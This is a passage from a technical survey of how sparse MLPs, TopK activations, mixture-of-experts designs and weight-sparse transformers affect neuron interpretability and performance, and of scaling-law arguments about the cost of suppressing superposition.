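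Small groups of these neurons can account for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When the team switched off all but 11 MLP neurons, the model kept 95% of that probability. Of 16 prompts, 15 reached this level with at most 50 neurons, and the median for those 15 was 12. But the model can sometimes make the same prediction without such a group. For one prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, yet removing them left about 90% of the probability.

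The residual stream of this model must still be in superposition, because the 40,960 neurons in its five layers each write their own vector into a stream of only 256 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues removed most of the sharing among neurons but did not prevent the residual stream from compressing the neurons' outputs. Takahashi and colleagues restricted the stream itself, which may be why their models lost so much more performance. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data and model sizes.

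Children's stories are also an easy test, because they have a small vocabulary and few of the rare names and facts that make superposition useful in ordinary text. The same constraint might hurt performance more on web text. Korznikov and colleagues say that a model this small can't handle abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. Their results show that most neurons in a language model can have a recognizable meaning if the model is made moderately wider, but not how wide a model that people use would need to be.

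### Larger models with sparse MLPs

Engineers have trained much larger models with few active neurons because skipping the inactive ones can save computation. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used ReLU, which lets neurons be exactly zero, and added a small penalty on the average size of the MLP activations. They trained models with and without the penalty on the same amount of web text and compared their average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

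| Parameters | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% |

The penalized models averaged only 24 to 39 active neurons per layer. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has 5,632 neurons per layer, the penalty reduced the average from 911 to fewer than 30, or about 0.5% of the layer. Performance began to suffer when the share fell below that. The sparse models also ran faster, by about 20% for the largest, because the team wrote software for graphics processors that skips inactive neurons.

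The increase in loss may matter more than the accuracies suggest. With penalties somewhat stronger than the one in the table, the loss rises by up to 2%, which Cetin and colleagues call negligible. By the power law used earlier, a 2% higher loss corresponds to a model about 23% smaller. Cetin and colleagues also use ReLU in their baselines and note that smoother activation functions do slightly but consistently better, so the gap to the best dense model would be slightly larger.

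An average penalty is also more flexible than TopK, because it lets the network use many neurons for tokens that require them. The tokens that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the average number. Fragments of web addresses, which are easy to continue, activated few neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. A model with K fixed at 8 or 64 activates the same number of neurons for both kinds of token, which may further reduce its performance.

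*Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the details of a TopK rule can matter as much as the sparsity itself. Its model is a version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, trained with the original recipe and the same number of parameters. Only 1,106 of the 13,824 neurons in each MLP (8%) are active on any token, and each token can attend to at most 256 others. The model nearly matched the original on standard benchmarks while using about 40% of the computation per token.

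A simpler TopK model with the same 8% of neurons active lost much more quality than the Spark model in a shorter training run. The two MLPs differ only in how they select neurons. The simpler model computes every neuron's full input before choosing. The Spark design chooses using 1,024 of the 2,304 input coordinates, then uses the rest only to scale the selected neurons' output. You et al. introduced this step to save computation and were surprised that it also improved quality. Part of the loss in other TopK experiments may therefore come from how they implement TopK, and better designs could avoid it.

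Neither of these teams scored its neurons for interpretability. The models with one active neuron described earlier show that sparse activations do not guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning, and features could easily share neurons in a layer where 1,106 are active. But these are the best available comparisons at this scale, and they suggest that activation sparsity alone need not reduce performance much. Running the automated test of Korznikov and colleagues on Cetin and colleagues' models could show how much interpretability this sparsity brings.

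### Training for interpretability directly

Sparsity is an indirect way to get interpretable neurons, but some researchers reward interpretability directly. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this in image models. It scores a neuron by the average similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. A separate, frozen model measures the similarity. The training loss includes a penalty for low scores.

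The team fine-tuned two image classifiers this way and reported accuracy gains, with less than 1% more training time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The largest gain was for the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 80.34% to 80.93% at the strongest penalty. At the three weaker penalties, accuracy was slightly lower than without the penalty, so the safest reading is that the penalty did no clear harm.

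This near-zero drop in performance applies to a single layer. The existing networks overfitted to a fixed set of images when the team applied the penalty to them directly, so the team added a new linear layer just before the final classification and applied the penalty there. The earlier layers could remain as polysemantic as before. A layer that only separates 10 to 1,000 classes may also have few features to store, unlike the layers of a language model.

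Other training losses can make a network easier to analyze without making its individual neurons more monosemantic. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained image models with a loss that is lower when related units are close together. At the strongest setting, clusters of neighboring units were 2.8 times as effective as random sets of the same size at reproducing the model's behavior. Standard scores for single-neuron monosemanticity did not change.

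Sparse attention is another partial approach. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that removes most of the attention connections from a finished language model. The paper reports that, after further training on long texts, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo used only about 0.4% of its attention connections, with a loss similar to the dense model's. On two long-context tests, the sparse model scored 91.9% and 92.2%, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the dense model. Sparse attention makes it easier to trace how information moves between tokens, but it does not restrict what each neuron represents.

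Gao and colleagues found that making their transformers' weights sparser also made the activations in the residual stream sparser, without a separate rule requiring it. In two weight-sparse models examined in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights had an interpretation that held up on new text, compared with about 1% in a dense model of comparable size.

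The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and represents text partly through concepts that its developers label in advance. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This comparison doesn't show how much the constraint reduces performance, because the models also differ in data and design. More compute would probably have improved Steerling-8B, so the constraint may account for only part of the gap. Measuring its effect would require a comparison with a model trained on the same data with the same compute, but without the concepts.

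## Do mixture-of-experts models avoid the cost?

A mixture-of-experts layer has many more neurons than it uses on any one token, and its router selects which ones to skip without computing them. The layer can therefore provide the width that monosemantic neurons seem to need with much less computation than a wide TopK layer. Its neurons do seem less polysemantic than those of dense models, though the comparison in the largest study favors the mixture models in several ways. However, the computer still has to store every expert, and in most available comparisons, a dense model with the same total number of parameters performs better.

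### Experts as one wide layer

Suppose a layer has M experts, each an MLP with D neurons. Expert j turns the input into a list of neuron activations z_j and multiplies it by an output matrix B_j. The router gives each expert a weight w_j, which is zero for all but k of them. Since w_j is a single number, it can move inside the product:

y = Σ w_j (B_j z_j) = Σ B_j (w_j z_j) = Bz

Here B is all the output matrices side by side, and z is all the weighted activations in one list. The layer is therefore equivalent to a single MLP with M × D neurons, except that the router's weights scale the activations and set those of unselected experts to zero. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* to argue that mixture-of-experts models are well suited to interpretability.

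Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts of 768 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons in total. Only eight experts run per token, so at most 6,144 neurons are active. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK model had to compute the input to every neuron to find the largest inputs. The router in Qwen3-30B-A3B computes only one score per expert, so it can rule out 94% of the neurons with 128 scores.

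The mixture-of-experts design weakens one reason for superposition. In a dense layer, a neuron reserved for a rare feature uses as much computation as any other, although it is almost always inactive. In a mixture of experts, it uses computation only when its expert runs, so the network can have many more such neurons for the same amount of computation.

However, the zeros come in blocks, one for each unselected expert. The neurons inside a selected expert don't have to be sparse, and most experts use smooth activation functions whose output is almost never exactly zero. In one of Yang and colleagues' models with GELU experts, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts were active on average. Features can share neurons inside such an expert just as they do in a dense layer.

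### Less superposition in a toy model

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) added experts to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each with its own matrix for compressing the features. They compared a dense model that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions with three mixtures that also had 20 dimensions in total, divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

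The dense model stored the most features per dimension. The mixture-of-experts models stayed closer to one, and the ratio fell as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues call this greater monosemanticity, but they mean less superposition. Their measure does not show whether features line up with individual neurons.

They suggest that such models may be more interpretable without performing worse. But the dense model had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Because the comparison held total size fixed, the mixtures used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on any input. In separate experiments with the number of active dimensions fixed, adding experts lowered the average loss.

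The paper also describes an extreme case in which superposition is unnecessary. If at most five of the 100 features are ever present at once, a network could have a separate five-dimensional expert for every possible set of five features. It would reproduce every input perfectly with very little computation, but it would need about 75 million experts.

### MoE-X

Yang and colleagues first used chess to test whether width and sparsity make neurons easier to interpret. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in written records of games. In chess, the true features are known in advance, since each of 12 kinds of piece is either present or absent on each of 64 squares. For each of these 768 features, the team found the neuron that detected it best and recorded that neuron's F1 score. They called the average of these scores coverage.

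A model with 8,192 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.53. A model with 2,048 neurons and a sparse autoencoder of 4,096 units had about as many parameters in total and scored 0.45. Coverage uses the best unit for each property, so the wide model also benefited from having twice as many candidates. In a later comparison, a dense model with 4,096 neurons scored 0.356. Either doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 neurons increased coverage greatly, or the two experiments differ in some other way.

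The evidence on sparsity is also mixed. Replacing GELU with ReLU or TopK usually raised coverage, although the sparsest models were not always the best. But in the later comparison, the dense ReLU model had lower coverage than the GELU model (0.312 versus 0.356).

The team then built MoE-X, a mixture of experts with two changes. The experts use ReLU, and the router prefers the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Counting the active neurons directly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number. For each input coordinate i, it treats an expert's weights as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². A neuron's input then also follows a normal distribution, and the expected number of active neurons is

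D · Φ(Σ μ_i x_i / √(Σ σ_i² x_i²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. In a chess model that used two of eight experts, ReLU with an ordinary router left about 313 neurons active, and the new router reduced this to 166.

The next table compares chess models with the same number of active parameters. Reconstruction measures how well one can rebuild the whole board using only neurons that detect a property with at least 95% precision. The Switch Transformer is a standard mixture-of-experts design from Google.

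| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Almost all of the gain in coverage comes from using experts, with no increase in loss. Adding ReLU alone raises the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, which is most of the further gain. The special router adds only about 0.01.

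MoE-X also benefited from earlier training, because the team initialized its experts with the weights of a trained dense model. Its advantage almost disappeared when they trained it from scratch. It then scored 0.398 on coverage and 0.657 on reconstruction, compared with 0.377 and 0.674 for a dense model that they trained for longer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to undertraining, since each expert receives only a quarter of the tokens. If they are right, the interpretability of a mixture depends partly on extra training.

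For language, the team trained models at two sizes on web text and measured their perplexity on four other collections.

| Model | OpenWebText | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 22.83 | 49.89 | 44.36 | 32.71 |
| GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoder | 31.60 | 55.33 | 49.16 | 38.21 |
| Switch, small | 18.36 | 45.22 | 38.90 | 27.63 |
| MoE-X, small | 19.42 | 43.80 | 42.58 | 28.11 |
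| GPT-2 medium | 17.19 | 37.87 | 35.70 | 24.31 |
| Switch, medium | 15.43 | 35.41 | 34.71 | 20.82 |
| MoE-X, medium | 14.78 | 35.01 | 35.16 | 21.34 |

MoE-X beats GPT-2 in every column, but this comparison is a poor measure of the performance lost to interpretability because the small MoE-X has 180 million active parameters and GPT-2 small has 124 million. The fair baseline is the Switch Transformer, which has the same size and number of experts as MoE-X. It does better than MoE-X on three of the four collections at the small size and on two at the medium size. Averaged over the four, MoE-X is worse by about 0.03 nats at the small size and level at the medium size.

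Yang and colleagues also ran the detection test on 1,000 random neurons per model. The small MoE-X did about as well as the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, and the medium one did better. MoE-X's neurons are part of the model itself, so studying them does not raise its perplexity the way inserting an autoencoder does.

### Monet and its composed experts

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried to make each expert so small that it would have a single meaning. The difficulty is that storing so many small experts takes a lot of memory. They calculate that PEER, an existing design with one neuron per expert, would add 103 billion parameters to a model with 1.3 billion active parameters if each layer had a million experts.

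Monet avoids this by assembling experts from shared parts. In one version, each layer has 512 input matrices and 512 output matrices, and every pairing counts as an expert. This gives 262,144 experts, but the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

This saving leaves the layer with only as many distinct neurons as 512 ordinary experts would have. An expert's neuron activations depend only on its input matrix, so the 512 experts that share an input matrix also share all their neurons. If one of those neurons has two meanings, both are present in all 512 experts.

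Park and colleagues trained Monet and ordinary dense models with the LLaMA architecture on 100 billion tokens each. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. For Monet, it shows the better of two versions.

| Dense model | Accuracy | Monet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 46.3% | 850 million parameters | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 48.4% | 1.4 billion | 47.8% |
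| 3.8 billion | 52.0% | 4.1 billion | 51.1% |

Monet scores 0.6 to 1.0 points lower despite having 8 to 10% more parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap is 0.7 to 1.7 points.

In return, some experts seem to have narrow roles. One responds to "Bay" in place names and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". When the team removed the experts that specialized in Python from a version trained on code, its score on Python problems fell by 30.6 points, while scores in five other programming languages fell by an average of 1.1 points. This is good evidence that groups of experts specialize, but the experiment didn't test individual neurons. In their chess comparison, Yang and colleagues found that both versions of Monet had lower coverage and reconstruction than the dense model. They suspect that the cause is Monet's routing method, which makes the experts' router weights depend on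 one another and so keeps the experts from working independently.

### Probing the neurons of larger models

The broadest evidence about ordinary mixture models comes from Herbst, Wermter and Lee's *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They used sparse probing to test six dense models and six mixtures of experts for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, LaTeX fractions, code comments and words in capitals. For each concept, they trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons in every layer of the dense models and in every expert of the mixtures, and reported the best result.

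In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often detected a concept almost as well as a larger group did. Dense models did much worse with one neuron and improved as the probe used more neurons. The difference held for nearly every concept and was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

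The most informative comparison is between OLMoE and OLMo-7B, two models from the same family with about 7 billion parameters each. OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of its parameters per token, yet its best single neurons detected the concepts better than OLMo-7B's did. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, rather than total size, is the main reason for the difference.

But the method allows more chances of finding a good neuron in the mixtures. A one-neuron probe uses the neuron whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, so there is one candidate per concept from each layer of a dense model and one from each expert in a mixture.

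| Model | Experts used per token | Candidates per concept | Average share of tokens reaching an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | all |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 25% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 6.25% |

Having more candidate neurons is partly a real advantage, since extra neurons are supposed to let a model represent more concepts. But it also makes it more likely that one of them scores well by luck, especially when each expert is tested on fewer tokens. Each concept starts with 5,000 tokens, a quarter of them reserved for testing, so a dense layer has 1,250 test tokens and an average OLMoE expert has about 156. Suppose every candidate had a true accuracy of 75%, and the one with the highest score on the test tokens was selected. Chance alone would make the best of OLMo-7B's 32 candidates look about 78% accurate, and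 the best of OLMoE's 1,024 about 86%. The number of candidates also rises as routing becomes sparser, so luck could produce some of the trend across models.

Herbst and colleagues scored each expert only on the tokens it received, so the router may also have inflated the scores by separating positive from negative examples beforehand. A probe that always predicts positive has an F1 of 0.67 when half the examples are positive and 0.95 when 90% are. If an expert receives mostly LaTeX fractions and the team did not rebalance its examples, even a neuron whose activity is unrelated to fractions would seem to detect them well.

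A fairer test would treat each neuron as part of the equivalent wide layer. It would score the neuron on every token, counting its activation as zero wherever its expert did not run, and would use separate data to choose the best neuron. Being inactive on negative examples would raise a neuron's score, but positive examples sent to other experts would lower it. Yang and colleagues' chess scores come closer to this test because they use the weighted activations of the whole layer, and they are also better for the ordinary mixture than for the dense model. Sparse routing therefore probably makes neurons less polysemantic, but the size of the effect is unclear.

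### Do whole experts have single meanings?

Herbst and colleagues argue that a single sentence can describe a whole expert. A language model wrote labels such as "closing LaTeX environments" for hundreds of experts, and a second model used them to judge which of 20 passages would activate each expert strongly. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. Always answering yes would have scored 0.67, since half the passages did activate the expert strongly.

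They also wrote prompts designed to activate 30 of OLMoE's experts. In most cases, the target expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. Because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, this mainly shows that the router selected the target expert, which would happen one time in eight by chance.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested the same labelling method on a broader sample, in which only 15% of passages were positive and always answering yes would score 0.26. The labels scored 0.31 on OLMoE, slightly worse than a simple list of each expert's most frequent tokens, and 0.38 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The judge also followed stricter instructions than in the original study, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a label can fit an expert's strongest activations without describing most of what the expert does.

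To see how varied an expert's inputs are, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They sorted each model's features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, all 20 features should fall into the same group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17 groups. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

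The paper gives two reasons for such combinations. First, unrelated subjects rarely appear together, so they interfere little when they share an expert. Second, training usually penalizes uneven use of experts, which spreads each subject over many experts when a batch of text covers only a few subjects.

These results are evidence against single-meaning experts, but the neurons within an expert could still each have a single meaning. The routing data don't show whether an expert with 1,024 neurons uses separate neurons for preprocessor directives and spices or the same neurons for both, which could work because the two seldom occur together.

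Experts look more coherent when researchers study their outputs. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured how much each expert contributed to each feature. One or two experts were the main contributors for 85 to 93% of the features. Of the features that one expert mainly produced, 87% concerned Java development, compared with 2% for the other experts. But another expert combined algorithms with exercise and health.

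Zhuo and colleagues used over a million features per layer, more than ten times the number of neurons. They chose that number, so it does not show how many features the model has. They also did not test whether reading the neurons directly would have worked. However, researchers who want a detailed account of a mixture-of-experts model still use the same tool that they use for dense models.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also gives little evidence that mixtures have more specialized features. It describes a variant of the sparse autoencoder trained on a mixture and a dense model together. The method found far fewer features specific to the mixture than to the dense model, and the mixture's were active more often. Nobody has yet checked what these features mean, and the method may not suit such different architectures.

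Making the experts smaller might separate their meanings, but superposition could return in combinations of experts. *Interpretable by Construction*, an online progress report on models with tiny experts, says that the project has not yet achieved experts with single meanings. A commenter notes that if one expert alone means "dog" and another alone means "cat", the two together could mean "bird". The project allows up to 12 active experts per layer, so many such combinations are possible. Its author plans to test whether pairs of experts are active together in ways that their separate meanings don't explain.

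### The cost in memory

The result for MoE-X depends heavily on whether one counts active or total parameters. The difference in parameter count between the small GPT-2 and the small MoE-X implies that each set of experts has about 56 million parameters. With eight sets, MoE-X has about 520 million in total. GPT-2 medium has only 354 million, yet its perplexity is lower on all four collections. The dense design is therefore clearly better at equal memory, although it uses about twice as many parameters per token.

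Park and colleagues' benchmarks suggest the same for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters in total, averaged 50.2% after 100 billion tokens. Their dense models averaged 48.4% with 1.3 billion parameters and 52.0% with 3.8 billion. The comparison is rough because the training data differed, but OLMoE performed like a dense model with more parameters than OLMoE's active count and far fewer than its total.

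Memory becomes a bigger problem as the number of experts grows. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) calls ordinary sparse designs parameter-inefficient when they have many experts, and proposes factorizing the weights. Monet's shared parts address the same problem, but they require experts to share neurons. Lasy and colleagues add that designs relying on very large numbers of experts for interpretability use more experts than is optimal for a given amount of computation.

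Many developers already accept the extra memory that mixtures need because they take less compute to run. For them, the relevant comparison is between an ordinary mixture and a more interpretable one. MoE-X is the most direct measurement of that difference, and it found that interpretability increased the loss by between zero and a few hundredths of a nat. However, the largest of these models had only 555 million active parameters, and the team did not show that most of its neurons have a single meaning. Nobody has measured how many more experts that would take, so the total memory needed is unknown.

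## Does the cost shrink or grow as models get larger?

The experiments so far cover too few model sizes to show whether the cost shrinks or grows with scale. The loss gap grew with depth in one set of models and stayed about the same in others. Even a constant gap is equivalent to a greater reduction in effective model size as models get larger. A theory that links superposition to the scaling of language models predicts a similar pattern for networks that cannot use superposition at all.

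### Three ways the cost can change

As models grow, three things can change: the gap in loss between the constrained and the ordinary model, the effective model size as a share of the real size, and how well the method produces monosemantic neurons.

The loss gap and the effective size can move in different directions. Suppose the loss of an ordinary model with N parameters is

L(N) = E + A / N^α

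where E is the floor that no amount of scale removes. The rest, A/N^α, is the reducible loss R. If a constrained model of the same size has a loss that is higher by g, it performs like an ordinary model with rN parameters, where

r = (1 + g/R)^(−1/α)

The table below is an illustration with α = 0.34, not a published result. (This exponent is larger than the 0.076 used earlier because the floor is now separate.)

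| Reducible loss of the ordinary model | Gap in nats | Performs like a model that is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 24% smaller |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 70% smaller |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 54% smaller |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 24% smaller |

Lowering the reducible loss R from 0.5 to 0.1 nats takes a model about 114 times as large. If the gap stays at 0.05 nats over that range, the size penalty rises from 24% to 70%. Even if the gap shrinks to 0.03 nats, the size penalty more than doubles. The size penalty stays constant only if the gap shrinks in proportion to R.

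Neither number is useful if the method stops making neurons more interpretable as models grow, because a constraint that no longer changes the neurons would not reduce performance either. In the SoLU experiments, the gain in interpretable neurons was much smaller in the 64-layer model than in the shallower ones.

### A theory that links superposition to scale

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how a network's loss depends on its width, with and without superposition. They used a version of the toy model described earlier, with n features and m dimensions, in which some features are more common than others, as in language.

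They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With strong decay, the network stored only about as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. When they changed the rule to push each feature's vector toward length 1, the network stored every feature, with overlapping vectors. They call this strong superposition.

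Under weak superposition, the loss comes almost entirely from the features that the network leaves out. A network that stores the m most common features perfectly has a loss of

L = (4/3) Σ p_i, summed over all features with rank i > m

where p_i is the probability that feature i is present, and 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature that is present. How fast this falls with width depends on how common the remaining features are. If p_i is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1 and far more features than dimensions, the loss falls as 1/m^(a−1). For a = 1.2, that is 1/m^0.2.

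Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between features. When features far outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap between two feature directions is at least about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The squared error from interference is proportional to this overlap, so the loss should fall as 1/m regardless of how common each feature is. In networks with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, the measured exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions.

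This rule doesn't hold when feature frequencies fall off steeply, with a above about 1.5. The rarest features then dominate the loss, and the exponent rises to about 2(a − 1), which is still twice the exponent without superposition.

### The test on language models

Liu, Liu and Gore then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the token's row in the output matrix as that feature's direction. The output matrix turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every token.

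Every token had a row of substantial length, and the vocabularies contain far more tokens than the models have dimensions, so the rows must overlap. Their average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, and the toy model predicts that loss falls as 1/m for such an exponent.

The team measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

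L = C / m^b + a constant

with one constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The best value of b was 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1. They also converted a published result for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Its reducible loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, which corresponds to a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

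### What this implies for a model without superposition

All the language models in this test used superposition, so the test does not show how a language model without it would scale. The following calculation illustrates what the toy model's formulas predict.

Suppose there are 50,000 features whose frequencies follow the same law as tokens, with a = 1. The loss is then proportional to ln(50,000/m) without superposition and to 1/m with it. Suppose also that suppressing superposition raises the reducible loss from 0.1 to 0.2 at a width of 1,000.

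| Width | Loss with superposition | Loss without | Gap | Performs like a model of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 500 (50% of its own) |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.165 | 0.115 | 610 (30%) |
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 0.129 | 0.104 | 770 (19%) |
| 8,000 | 0.013 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 1,070 (13%) |

The gap hardly changes at first and then slowly shrinks. But the effective width falls from half of the real width to about an eighth. At a width of 50,000, every feature would have its own dimension and the loss without superposition would fall to zero. Language probably has far more features than a vocabulary has tokens, so real models may be far below the width they would need.

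Here m is the width of the hidden state, not the number of MLP neurons. SoLU, TopK inside the MLP and mixtures of experts all still allow superposition in the hidden state, so the prediction doesn't apply directly to them. In the closest experiment, which applied TopK to the hidden states, the loss gap barely changed when the width doubled from 1,024 to 2,048. This fits the pattern in the table, but the range is short, and a limit of 64 active coordinates discourages superposition without ruling it out.

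### Width accounts for only part of the loss

Other work suggests that superposition affects only part of the reducible loss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) fitted about 200 Chinchilla results with separate terms for width, depth and amount of training data. The width term fell with an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08, close to the predicted 1, and the depth term with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. The paper attributes the depth term to many similar layers averaging out one another's errors, which is unrelated to superposition.

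Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these terms into a single law:

L = c_D / D^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L₀

where D is the number of training tokens, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the floor. When the shape of the model and the amount of data are the best possible for a given amount of compute, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1. The width term is then a third of the reducible loss.

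They argue that changes to the architecture or the data usually change the coefficients in this law but not the exponents. This distinction is crucial for interpretability methods. If a constraint doubles c_m, the width and depth terms together rise from 3 units to 5. In an ordinary model with the best balance of width and depth, their sum falls inversely with the cube root of the number of parameters, so the constrained model performs like an ordinary one with (3/5)³, or 22%, as many parameters. This penalty is heavy, but the percentage is the same at every size, and the gap in nats shrinks as models grow.

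If a constraint instead makes the width term fall more slowly than 1/m, the penalty grows with model size. Mild constraints may change only the coefficient, while a complete ban on superposition should change the exponent. Distinguishing the two would require training constrained models at several widths. Liu and Gore present fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more verification, and they did not test it on models trained for interpretability.

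### Small experiments may understate the cost

The 1/m law also fails when the network is too narrow. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the toy model with 10,000 equally common features, of which about 50 were present at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the others, even though all were equally useful. Above a critical width, the network stored every feature. The critical width grows approximately as

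k · ln(n/k)

where k is the average number of features present at once. In this example, the expression comes to about 265, though the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Well below the critical width, the loss depends only weakly on width and is close to that of a network that stores nothing. Superposition can't help much there, so suppressing it would raise the loss only slightly. Well above the critical width, the loss with superposition falls approximately as 1/m, whereas without superposition it falls only as fast as the share of features that the network drops.

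The paper's formulas for the two cases imply that, in this example, the loss without superposition is roughly 7 times the loss with it at a width of 1,000 and 12 times at 2,000. These figures are rough because the formula for superposition is exact only in the limit of very many features. But they suggest that an experiment on a small network could show a negligible increase in loss that becomes large at greater widths.

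Language models may behave similarly. Guo and colleagues cite distillation experiments, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger one. When the student was narrower than a critical width of the same form, its loss plateaued, which the experimenters attributed to dropped features.

### Objections to the theory

Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix, but not that they show what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. Many other quantities also change as models get wider. A better test would directly change the amount of interference, or change how common the features are, and check whether the loss changes as predicted. They also stress that the 1/m law depends on how feature frequencies are distributed, as the exception for steep distributions shows.

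Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge several of these limits. They did not solve the toy model mathematically, and they can't say why ordinary language models, which don't use their special weight rule, have strong superposition. They also point out that an exponent near 1 could partly reflect errors in processing, if these happen to shrink at a similar rate.

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that the width law doesn't cover depth, even though widening a model without adding parameters means removing layers. The paper compares 152 shapes of small language models with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew roughly as the 0.46 power of the number of parameters, which implies that the best width grew as the 0.27 power. Ten times as many parameters would then mean about 2.9 times as many layers but only 1.9 times the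 width. Under the law of Liu and Gore, both would grow by a factor of about 2.2.

A model's shape matters because some constraints may add to the performance gap in every layer, as TopK on the hidden states seems to do. The gap in a larger model would then depend mainly on how many layers its designers add. According to Liu, Liu and Gore, models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth, so under this kind of constraint the gap would widen over that range.

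### Weight-sparse transformers

The weight-sparse transformers give more direct evidence on whether models stay interpretable as they grow. Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the average size of a circuit, the set of connections a model needs for one of their 20 coding tasks. Making the weights sparser shrank the circuits but worsened performance. Increasing the hidden dimension while keeping the number of layers fixed improved this trade-off, so a larger model could have smaller circuits at the same loss, or a lower loss with circuits of the same size.

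This is the most encouraging result on scale, but the larger models had more weights in total, including zeros, and so took more compute to train. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The 20 tasks were the same at every size, so the result does not show how complicated the circuits for harder tasks would be. The team expects them to be extremely large.

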